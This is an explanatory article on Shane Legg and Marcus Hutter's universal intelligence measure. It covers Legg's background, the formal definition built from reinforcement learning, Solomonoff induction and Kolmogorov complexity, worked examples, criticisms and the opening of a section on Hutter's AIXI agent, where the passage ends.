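# Universal intelligence and machine superintelligence in Shane Legg's work before DeepMind

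## Shane Legg's path to the question and the concepts his definition uses

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence for any system that can perceive and act, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, developed it between 2004 and 2008 at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Their score, Υ (upsilon), adds up the reward a system can expect to earn in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Legg put the definition at the centre of his doctoral thesis in 2008. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, the London company that is now Google DeepMind.

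Legg's definition uses mostly existing concepts from reinforcement learning (the study of machines that learn from reward), probability theory and the theory of computation. He had worked with some of them for a decade before he combined them.

### From Auckland to London

Legg took his first degree at the University of Waikato and then a master's at the University of Auckland, where he wrote a thesis on Solomonoff induction under the mathematician Cristian Calude. Solomonoff induction is a theory of ideal prediction that later supplied much of the mathematics behind Υ, Legg's measure of intelligence. Before starting his doctorate, Legg worked in software, including at Webmind, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

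That connection led to Legg's part in naming "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual term for AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative and emailed friends for alternatives. According to Goertzel in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Legg came up with the phrase. Goertzel gave the same account in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013). But Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur, told the interviewer Camille Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. Goertzel and Voss were recalling events from years earlier and have some stake in the credit, but both say Legg was involved. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase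 in a 1997 article on future technology.

Legg then spent four years at IDSIA under Hutter. In the late 1990s Hutter had extended Solomonoff's theory from predicting to acting, which produced AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Legg's question grew out of this work, because calling a theoretical agent extremely intelligent requires explaining what intelligence is. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) complained that AI books rarely do this. They mention the Turing test, remark that the concept is poorly defined, and move on to algorithms. Legg therefore collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers (Goertzel puts the number above 70) and looked for what they shared. He also saw that if AIXI really was an optimally intelligent agent, the theory behind it might yield a measure of intelligence for every other agent.

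The idea reached print in four steps. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), a two-page paper in a conference proceedings, Legg and Hutter proposed that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Even this short paper drew articles in *New Scientist* and a French magazine. In the eight-page *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they presented the equation with its supporting argument and warned that such a bold initiative would meet resistance. In the full journal article, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they added a survey of psychological theories, a comparison with rival tests and replies to critics. Legg's thesis followed in June 2008. Its first and fourth chapters reworked the article, and other chapters drew on separate papers about AIXI and the limits of computable predictors. Legg says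 that the formulation of the measure is his own and that it re-expresses an ordering of agents Hutter had already defined.

Legg defended the thesis in Lugano on 17 June 2008. USI's notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists a five-member committee that included Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA.

Legg wrote that only a handful of researchers were then trying to define and measure machine intelligence, "mostly in obscurity", and that academics barely knew of AIXI. He thanked the Swiss National Science Foundation for funding research that many funders would have refused. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he learned only in 2006, at a workshop he ran in Bethesda, Maryland, that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, which they kept quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. Goertzel had reason to believe in a hidden following, since he was trying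 to build a movement and raise money for his own work, but his account fits Legg's. Recognition for Legg's thesis came from outside the universities, as a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit.

After his doctorate, Legg held a postdoctoral position in finance at Lugano. He then moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where in 2009 he met Demis Hassabis, his future co-founder at DeepMind.

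### Agent, environment and reward

Legg and Hutter describe every test of intelligence as a loop between an agent, written π, and an environment, written μ. The agent receives perceptions and chooses actions, and the environment receives the actions and returns perceptions. Each perception consists of an observation, which is ordinary information, and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent and environment take turns, producing a history of observations, rewards and actions.

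Formally, the agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the whole history so far. The environment is a rule that does the same for each possible next perception. The framework doesn't restrict what goes on inside the agent, which could be a learning algorithm, a program that prints digits of a constant, or a person pressing buttons.

The reward channel is a way to give a goal to an arbitrary system. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and explaining the goal in words would require a command of language that even a clever dog lacks. Legg and Hutter instead borrowed a method from animal psychology, where experimenters reward the behaviour they want and leave the animal to work out what earns the food. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, while the environment determines whether that means winning a game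 or solving a puzzle. They acknowledge that, with this method, a low score may mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it never discovered what the task was.

In the 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter conceded that placing the reward in the environment is a simplification. The universe does not supply rewards, and pain and pleasure depend on how a creature's own body interprets events. But an agent with full control of its rewards could give itself the maximum forever. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. They treated this system as part of the environment because modelling it separately made no difference to the mathematics they needed.

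Their working example is a coin game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the agent guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A correct guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other results a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If both coins instead land heads with some unknown probability p, two heads occur with probability p² and one head with probability 2p(1 − p), so guessing two is better once p is above two thirds. An agent that always guesses one does well with fair coins but badly with loaded ones. The definition is meant to reward agents that can adapt, for example by keeping count of the heads.

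### When the reward arrives

"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous, because rewards arrive over time. Legg compares a steady agent, which earns 0.5 per round, with an exploring agent, which earns 0.1 per round for the first 90 rounds and 1 per round afterwards. The steady agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 rounds, but the exploring agent leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000.

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks as the reward gets further away. With a discount rate of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and the same reward 100 steps away counts as little more than 0.004. An agent's value in an environment, written V, is the discounted total reward it can expect. In the comparison above, the exploring agent has the higher value only if the discount rate exceeds about 0.991.

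For a universal definition this is awkward. A rate of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of about 20 steps, and Legg and Hutter point out that for every horizon there is some task that requires a longer one. Looking five moves ahead will do for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They considered a discount that falls with the square of the time, under which an agent looks ahead roughly as far as it has already lived. In the end they removed the discount altogether and admitted only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. Value becomes a plain expected sum:

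V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in successive rounds, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An environment can meet the condition by giving rewards of up to a half in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. Each environment now has its own balance between early and late reward, so the definition no longer needs a setting that someone has to choose.

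### What "computable" means

The phrase "a wide range of environments" needs a limit, so Legg and Hutter include only computable environments. Something is computable if a fixed program can calculate it to any desired accuracy on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory named after Alan Turing.

The definition admits only computable environments, which can be listed one after another as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on because each has a program. Probability theory allows uncountably many environments, too many for any list to contain, and most have no finite description. No computer could run a test in an environment without a finite description, and most such environments would have little structure for an agent to learn.

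The restriction requires only the probabilities to be computable, not the outcomes. No program can predict a run of fair coin tosses, but a very short one can calculate that each toss has a one-half probability of landing heads, so the coin game qualifies. In the 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter added that nobody had shown a physical system to lie outside the computable class. This argument relies on the absence of a counterexample, but it is strong because such a system would upset a basic assumption of computer science.

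### Occam's razor and the length of programs

An agent in an unknown environment has to guess its rules from limited experience, which is never enough to settle them. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with an IQ-test-style question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Other formulas can continue the sequence with any fifth number. People choose 10 because "add two each time" is the simpler rule, and testers mark 10 as correct for the same reason.

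This preference is Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the most likely. It is named after the medieval friar William of Ockham. Legg pairs it with an older principle from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that one should keep every explanation consistent with the evidence. The two are compatible because the odd formula remains possible but starts with a much lower probability than the simple rule.

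Using the razor in an equation requires a number for simplicity, which Kolmogorov complexity, written K, provides. The complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a tiny program can produce it by printing a zero in a loop. A trillion digits from fair coin tosses will almost certainly have no such shortcut, so the shortest program must be about as long as the string itself. This is because there are fewer short programs than long strings. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can have a program that is more than ten bits shorter than the string.

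An object can look complicated and still have low complexity in this sense. The digits of π look random, for example, but a short program can generate them endlessly. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every object.

The complexity of a hypothesis also determines its probability. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, every extra bit halves the chance of producing that particular program. A hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits therefore receives a weight of 2 to the power of minus K. This weighting is called the universal prior, where "prior" means the weight a hypothesis has before any evidence comes in.

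### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned these ideas into a complete method of prediction. It is based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, which multiplies the prior credit of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the credits so that they add up to 1.

Legg illustrates the rule with a coin that may be fair, double-headed or double-tailed, each with a prior probability of one third. Four tosses all come up heads. This contradicts the double-tailed hypothesis, whose probability drops to zero and can never recover. A fair coin could produce four heads, but only with probability 1/16, so the probability that the coin is fair falls to 1/17. The double-headed hypothesis now has the remaining 16/17. To forecast the fifth toss, a Bayesian averages the predictions of the surviving hypotheses,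 weighted by their probabilities, rather than relying on the most probable one alone. This gives heads a probability of 33/34.

Bayes' rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to start with or how much probability to give each. If each gets an equal share, the probabilities depend on how the list is drawn up. A fair coin starts at one third if the options are "biased to heads", "biased to tails" and "fair", but at one half if they are "biased" and "fair". Solomonoff's approach specifies both the list and the probabilities. The list contains every computable probability distribution (along with some that a computer can only approximate), and the universal prior gives each its starting probability. Regrouping the hypotheses in simple ways then changes the prior by no more than a constant factor.

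The predictor is the mixture of all these hypotheses, written ξ. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that it learns remarkably fast. Let some unknown computable process μ generate an endless string of zeros and ones. At each step t, compare the probability that ξ gives to the next digit with the true probability under μ, and call the expected squared difference S(t). Then:

S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

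The left side has infinitely many terms, and the right side is a fixed number, roughly 0.35 times the complexity of the process. If the shortest description of the process takes 1,000 bits, the total error over all time is below 347, so the individual errors must approach zero. These are errors in the predicted probabilities, not wrong guesses about outcomes. For a fair coin, the mixture's probability for heads approaches one half, though even a perfect predictor guesses wrong half the time.

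The proof uses the fact that the mixture ξ includes μ itself, with weight 2 to the power of −K(μ). The probability that ξ gives to any string is therefore at least that weight times the true probability. A standard inequality converts this bound into the limit on total error.

Nobody can run the method, however. To find the shortest program for a string, one would have to try all the shorter candidates, and some of them would run for ever. Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop, so one may not know whether a candidate that is still running will ever print the string. One can lower an estimate of K by finding shorter programs, as compression software roughly does, but one never knows that the minimum has been reached. A computer can likewise approach the mixture's probabilities from below without ever learning how far off it is. Legg wrote that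 without this obstacle, Solomonoff induction would be the ultimate all-purpose predictor.

Solomonoff's theorem concerns prediction alone, and it assumes that forecasts do not affect what they predict, just as an astronomer's forecast does not move the planets. A chess player's moves change what the opponent does next, so the player has to choose actions as well as predict. Legg and Hutter therefore built their definition on the loop of action and reward and used Solomonoff's prior to weight the environments.

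## The definition of universal intelligence, step by step

### From expert definitions to one sentence

To tie their formula to the ordinary concept of intelligence, Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions that psychologists gave between 1905 and 2003. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, defined intelligence in terms of good judgement and adapting oneself to circumstances. W. V. Bingham defined it as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and David Wechsler as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg preferred "successful intelligence", the skill of achieving whatever one wants in life, whether good grades or a career in basketball. Dean Simonton's definition, which refers to abilities that lead to "successful adaptation to a wide range of environments", is closest to the wording that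 Legg and Hutter adopted.

All ten definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, whether a problem, a situation or an environment. They also link intelligence to success, which implies a goal, but they don't specify the goal. Their emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into their informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

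Legg and Hutter chose these ten definitions because they are similar, so the agreement among the ten is not evidence of a consensus in psychology. A statement signed by 52 experts instead lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter replied that intelligence is the effect of such abilities, and they left the list open because a machine might succeed through capacities that humans lack. They rejected Lewis Terman's definition, the ability to carry on abstract thinking, because it only moves the problem to defining abstract thought.

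Herbert Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity" raises the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but the adult makes fewer mistakes. Legg and Hutter focus on the time taken to solve a problem. A solution found immediately may only reflect experience, and one found eventually may only require trying every possibility. They therefore take intelligence to be the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

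In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter accepted that some researchers would still disagree with their definition, but added that even these researchers would want machines to have the ability it describes. That ability is therefore worth measuring even if the definition doesn't capture what the word "intelligence" means.

### Agent and environment as probabilities

The agent's rule is written π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂), the probability of action a₃ in the third round given the observations (o), rewards (r) and actions (a) before it. An agent that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gives one action a probability of 1. The environment's rule, μ(oₖrₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … aₖ₋₁), likewise gives the probability of the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter allow only a finite set of possible actions and perceptions, because no agent should be able to take in or give out unlimited information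 in a single round.

The coin game, in which the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads, shows what such a rule looks like. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, the environment is this table:

| Agent's guess | No heads | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | probability 1/4, reward 1 | probability 1/2, reward 0 | probability 1/4, reward 0 |
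| 1 | probability 1/4, reward 0 | probability 1/2, reward 1 | probability 1/4, reward 0 |
| 2 | probability 1/4, reward 0 | probability 1/2, reward 0 | probability 1/4, reward 1 |

The table fully specifies the environment. The best agent for it is just as easy to write down, since it guesses "1" with probability 1 whatever the history. An agent that counts heads and changes its guess when the coins look loaded can be written as a longer rule of the same kind.

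### Goals as a limited supply of reward

The second phrase in the sentence is "achieve goals". Legg and Hutter measure only the intelligence an agent shows in pursuing a goal. They concede that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without pursuing anything, but nobody could observe such intelligence, and it would have no practical consequences. In the mathematics, the reward represents the goal, and the agent's value V is the total reward it can expect.

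The definition requires that an environment's total reward never exceed 1, which rules out the original coin game because it can pay a dollar every round forever. A simple fix is to pay 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round and halve the payment in each later round. With fair coins, always guessing one head then has a value of 0.5, guessing at random has a value of 1/3, and always guessing no heads has a value of 0.25. If each coin lands heads nine times out of ten, the value of always guessing one head falls to 0.18, while always guessing two has a value of 0.81.

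This repair makes seven eighths of the reward available in the first three rounds, so an agent that needs twenty rounds to notice the loaded coins gains almost nothing from noticing. Another version of the game could give a reward of one thousandth for each correct guess over a thousand rounds, which would leave plenty of time to learn. Both versions count towards the score, because both are computable environments with a total reward of at most 1. Legg argues in his thesis that because the definition includes every environment of this kind, it also includes every possible preference between early and late reward.

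### A wide range of environments

Legg and Hutter illustrate "a wide range" with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

The range also has to include environments where the agent learns as it goes. Psychologists call ordinary IQ tests static because they present one-off problems, and so measure what a person can already do. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may do badly. In a dynamic test, the examiner sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt, so the test measures how well the person uses the feedback. Psychologists rarely use dynamic tests because they take a lot of the examiner's time and leave more room for the examiner's biases. When the test is for a machine, a program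 can act as the examiner, which removes much of the difficulty.

Legg and Hutter include only computable environments. They argue that a wider range would not be useful, because the measure would then have to test agents on well-defined problems that no computer could simulate. This would seem to contradict the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted principle that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure.

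### Why simple environments count for more

The next step is to combine an agent's values in infinitely many environments into one number. The environments cannot all have the same weight, because equal positive weights, however small, would add up to infinity, and zero weights would make every agent's score zero.

Legg and Hutter choose the weights from the agent's point of view. An agent that has to guess what kind of environment it is in should use Occam's razor, and a measure of intelligence should reward it for doing so, at least on average.

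They use a macabre game to show why the words "on average" matter. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or no?" If the player says yes, the player gets the note; otherwise the questioner keeps it. The questioner then does the same with the next note. After a few rounds any intelligent player will say yes every time. But the questioner has decided in advance to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

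Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward the actions most likely to succeed, even if they sometimes fail. Their definition does this through its weights. The game with the gunman is a computable environment, and the dim player may do better in it. But the game's program needs extra instructions for the thirteenth round, so it gets less weight than the plain game in which saying yes is always rewarded.

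An agent that follows Occam's razor can still act against the simplest hypothesis. Legg points out that if one simple hypothesis favours one action and many slightly more complex ones favour another, the more complex ones may together be more likely to be right.

### Complexity is not difficulty

Legg and Hutter show that a complex environment can be easy, although psychologists often describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. They imagine an environment with many complex relationships between actions and observations, in which the reward is always as high as possible whatever the agent does. This environment is complex because the shortest program that describes it is long, but it is also as easy as an environment can be, since even an agent that does nothing receives the maximum reward.

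Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. Complexity here means the length of the solution, not its running time. For example, a fairly short program could play perfect chess by exhaustive search, although no computer could ever finish the search.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor is a rule about hypotheses. It concerns how likely a description of the world is to be true, regardless of how hard it would be to earn reward in that world. If two environments always give the maximum reward, they are equally easy, but the simpler one is more likely under the razor. Weighting by difficulty would test agents on a different distribution from the one that an agent using the razor expects.

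Legg is less strict in the thesis, where he grants that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution "may have some merit". He notes that some prediction methods do something similar when they combine the forecasts of many "experts" and give the simpler ones more weight, which can work well in practice. He therefore bases his choice between the two weightings on a strict reading of Occam's razor, and does not claim to have shown that the alternative fails.

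### The formula

With K(μ) for the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, and V(π, μ) for the value of agent π in it, universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. V measures the agent's ability to achieve goals, the sum over E covers the wide range of environments, and the weight reflects Occam's razor.

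The score Υ always lies between 0 and 1. It cannot be negative, because rewards are never negative. The upper limit depends on the reference machine being a "prefix" machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. Suppose again that coin tosses write the program bit by bit. They can produce at most one valid program, because the machine stops reading as soon as it has one. The probabilities of all valid programs therefore add up to at most 1, a result called the Kraft inequality. Each environment's weight is the probability of its shortest program, so the weights also add up to at most 1. No value exceeds 1 either, so Υ cannot exceed 1.

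Every agent scores above 0, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, and below 1, because others never give any.

Legg notes that Υ(π) also equals the agent's value in a single environment, the weighted mixture ξ. In effect, an examiner picks an environment by tossing coins and places the agent in it without telling the agent which one it is. Υ(π) is the average reward the agent would collect over many such trials, counting zero whenever the tosses fail to pick an environment. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, achieves the highest average.

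An agent's universal intelligence score does not depend on how other agents perform. IQ ranks a person within a population, and Legg and Hutter thought this unsuitable for machines because some machines may be many orders of magnitude better than others and the population changes with the technology.

### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. A generalist does very well in the simplest and poorly in the others. A specialist performs perfectly in the most complex and poorly in the others.

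| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Contribution | Specialist's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0.2 | 0.0063 | 0.1 | 0.0031 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 ≈ 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 0.0039 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.119** | | **0.020** |

These numbers are illustrative, since the real sum has infinitely many terms and nobody knows the exact complexities, but they show how the weights work. The generalist scores about six times as much as the specialist, although a plain average of the three values gives both agents 0.4. The specialist's perfect record in the 8-bit environment adds 0.0039 to its score, less than the 0.0125 it gets for earning a tenth of the reward in the 3-bit environment, the simplest of the three. To overtake the generalist, it would have to raise its value in the 3-bit environment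 from 0.1 to about 0.9.

### A definition that nobody can calculate

No computer can calculate Υ, because its formula includes K, which is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition doesn't have to be a practical way of measuring, and they use randomness as an example. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests. But if the battery were the definition, someone could build a sequence that had a hidden pattern but passed every test, and it would count as random.

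Legg and Hutter prefer to define the concept cleanly and accept that any test will only approximate it. The comparison supports their view that an incomputable definition can be legitimate. It does not show that anyone can approximate this one well, and Legg's thesis left that work as a substantial separate project.

### Ranking simple agents

Legg and Hutter check that the formula agrees with common sense by ranking a series of agents. The lowest is the random agent, which chooses each action by chance, though an agent trying to fail could score lower. The random agent still gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern.

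Deep Blue also scores very low. Its value is high in chess, but chess has a small weight, and its value is poor in every other environment. If the shortest program for chess and an opponent were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, which is less than 10^(−301). Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, quotes Legg and Hutter as content with this result because they regard intelligence as a strong ability to adapt.

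In his thesis, Legg also imagines an agent that can learn only to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111…. These environments have very short programs, so the agent scores higher than Deep Blue. Legg admits that most people would expect the reverse, but replies that such cases arise only with artificial constructions, since any human who can play chess can also learn to expect another zero. That is true of humans, but the measure is meant for machines, and most AI systems built by 2008 were narrow. Legg accepts that, by this measure, the field had gone backwards as it moved from simple general systems to powerful specialised ones.

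The next agent is a basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some structure this agent can use, so it should score higher than both the random agent and Deep Blue.

They then give the basic learner a longer memory. In one environment, the agent can go up or down and observes nothing except its reward. It receives 2^(−k) in round k if its action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate, but the basic learner cannot find it because its table does not record its own last action. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can connect the reward to the change of action. If the setup is taken literally, even this agent would need to round off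 its rewards, because the reward is a different size in every round and the same table entry would rarely come up twice.

The last improvement is looking ahead, illustrated by a playground slide. In round k, the agent at the bottom can rest, which earns 2^(−k−4), or climb, which earns nothing. If it climbs, it slides back down in round k+1 and earns 2^(−k−1). An agent that considers only the next reward will rest. An agent that adds up the next two rewards will climb, because climbing and sliding earns 0.5 × 2^(−k), while resting twice earns about 0.09 × 2^(−k).

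Legg and Hutter thus rank four agents, from lowest to highest: Deep Blue, the basic learner, the learner with a longer memory and the learner that looks ahead. They also place the random agent below the basic learner, but do not compare it with Deep Blue. They argue for these inequalities but do not prove any of them. They qualify their claims with phrases such as "in general" and "for almost all" environments, and in the thesis Legg says that a more flexible agent "typically" has a higher value.

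The slide shows why the caution is necessary. Over its lifetime, an agent that always climbs collects about 0.33 units of reward, one that always rests collects about 0.06, and the random agent, which climbs half the time, collects 0.225. Legg and Hutter suppose that the basic learner settles on resting and acts at random one time in ten. It then collects about 0.08, roughly a third of what the random agent gets. So the basic learner does worse than the random agent in an environment that has a short program and therefore a substantial weight.

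A proof would have to show that the learner's gains in other environments outweigh such losses in an infinite sum whose weights nobody can calculate. The claim about longer memory has a similar gap. A larger table can represent more patterns, but it takes longer to fill, and slow learning loses reward in environments that give most of it early. The ranking is plausible. Legg and Hutter say that for more complex agents, it is usually difficult to establish which scores higher.

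Legg and Hutter did not say where humans fall in the order. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and the environments in E are far more varied. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score as high as a person, and said that only experiments could settle this.

### Compared with the Turing test

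The best-known alternative in 2007 was the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which judges converse by text with a human and a machine. If they cannot reliably tell which is which, the machine counts as intelligent. Legg and Hutter credit Turing with avoiding the problem of definition, but they think his test measures the wrong thing. To pass, a machine needs a detailed model of human knowledge and habits. It must also hide its strengths, for instance by pretending to be slow at arithmetic and making typing errors. Legg told Fievet that he and Hutter wanted a broader concept, with human intelligence as a special case.

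They also object that the result depends on the judges, whereas universal intelligence is defined without judges. In one contest, judges took a human for a machine, and one explained that no human being could know so much about Shakespeare.

Their remaining complaint is that the Turing test is too far out of reach to guide research. It gives only a pass or a fail, so it cannot distinguish between two learning algorithms that are both far from human level, as every algorithm was in 2007. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest, tried to make the test manageable by restricting the topics of conversation, but according to Legg and Hutter this only encouraged the leading entrants to concentrate on faking human weaknesses. Υ gives a number to any agent, so in principle it could measure a small improvement in a simple learner. Legg and Hutter were writing long before chatbots based on large language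 models, and their complaint about research belongs to that period, but their complaint about imitation does not depend on how good the machines are.

One clear advantage of the Turing test is that people can run it. In the thesis, Legg scored eleven proposals on ten desirable properties. The Turing test earned no outright "yes", although he called four of its scores debatable, including practicality. Universal intelligence earned a "yes" on everything except practicality. He warned that readers might dispute some of the scores, and the "yes" for being unbiased is disputable because he conceded that a different reference machine can change how agents rank. Both approaches judge only behaviour, so the philosopher Ned Block's objection that a giant table of stored answers could pass applies to both.

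### Does it only restate reinforcement learning?

Legg and Hutter presented the work at several conferences and recorded the reactions. The most common criticism was that the definition was obviously wrong, because no equation could capture intelligence. Nobody who held this view would explain it further, even when one of the two researchers followed a critic out of the conference centre and down the street to ask. The second most common criticism was that the definition was obviously right and everybody already knew it. These critics said Legg and Hutter had only described reinforcement learning.

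Legg and Hutter concede much of this objection. They write that for anyone who already accepts reinforcement learning as the most general way to describe an intelligent system, the equation follows "in a fairly straightforward way" once Occam's razor and some complexity theory are added. They answer that nobody had put these pieces together before, and that they also had to argue that the equation describes intelligence. In support, they point to the steps leading from expert definitions to the formula, its sensible ranking of simple agents, and the mathematical results about AIXI.

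The main support for the measure is the argument that derives it from definitions of intelligence. The ranking of agents is informal, and the results about AIXI show that an agent with a very high score is powerful, not that the score measures intelligence. The formula does add something to reinforcement learning, which can describe any task but leaves the researcher to choose the tasks. Legg and Hutter replaced that choice with a fixed rule that covers every computable task and assigns each one a weight.

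### Does the No Free Lunch theorem forbid it?

Bruce Edmonds raised a more technical objection in 2006, arguing that universal definitions of intelligence are impossible. He relied on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, according to the theorem, every search method does equally well on average if all possible problems are equally likely. If that applied to agents, no agent could be more intelligent than another in general.

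A small example shows that the theorem depends on all strings being equally likely. A predictor guesses the second digit of a three-digit binary string from the first, and the third from the first two. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, every predictor gets one of its two guesses right on average. But if 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six strings 1/12 each, a predictor that expects each digit to repeat the one before gets 1.33 guesses right on average, while one that expects each digit to change gets only 0.67.

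Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply because it assumes equal weights, and theirs are very unequal. The reply is mathematically sound, and it also shows how much their measure depends on the universal prior. A high score means that an agent does well if simple environments are more common. The equation gives no reason to think that they are, so the reason has to come from Occam's razor.

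They acknowledged that a more general theorem of the same kind might one day limit the scores of computable agents, although not of AIXI, which no computer can run. They knew of no such theorem in 2007, but said that one would suggest their definition was too broad. They also speculated that if feasible machines had an upper limit and humans scored above it, then something in the human mind must be incomputable and of practical use.

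### What if the universe is not computable?

The definition covers only computable environments, so an agent's score might be a poor predictor of its performance in a universe that no computer could simulate. Some people believe for philosophical reasons that our universe is like this, for instance because they think free will requires it.

Legg and Hutter reply that all the laws of standard physics are computable in the relevant sense, which requires only that the probabilities of events be computable. Chaotic systems can be extremely hard to calculate, but they meet this condition, and so does quantum theory. A quantum computer may solve some problems faster than an ordinary computer, but an ordinary computer can solve the same problems given enough time.

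If physicists discovered an incomputable process, Legg and Hutter expect that a stronger model of computation would follow and that someone could rebuild the definition on it. This is a hope, since nobody has yet had to develop the mathematics, and rebuilding the definition would mean that the present formula had been provisional.

Legg and Hutter's better argument holds even if physicists find that the universe is incomputable. All known physics is computable, so a computable model would still be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations. An agent that could cope with many computable environments would therefore probably cope with most of an incomputable universe too. The exceptions would be situations in which the incomputable part affected the rewards available to the agent, and there a high Υ would give no assurance of success.

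## AIXI, the agent that scores highest

Υ measures how well an agent chooses its actions but does not specify how to choose them. Hutter had described a method in 2000, seven years before the journal article on Υ. His *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined Solomonoff induction with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions under uncertainty. He named the resulting agent AIξ, after the symbol for Solomonoff's mixture, and asked readers to write it as AIXI.

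If an agent knows its environment μ exactly, its best behaviour is easy to define. The agent considers every sequence of actions and perceptions that could follow, works out how likely each is under μ, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter wrote that this was not new. But an agent rarely knows μ, so Hutter replaced it with the mixture ξ, as Solomonoff had done for prediction.

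### The equation

In round k, AIXI chooses its action as follows:

next action = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(a₁x₁ … aₘxₘ)

Here a is an action and x is a perception, which includes a reward r. The bracket after each operator names what it ranges over. The last term is the mixture:

ξ(a₁x₁ … aₘxₘ) = the sum of 2^(−length of q) over every program q that outputs x₁ … xₘ when it receives a₁ … aₘ

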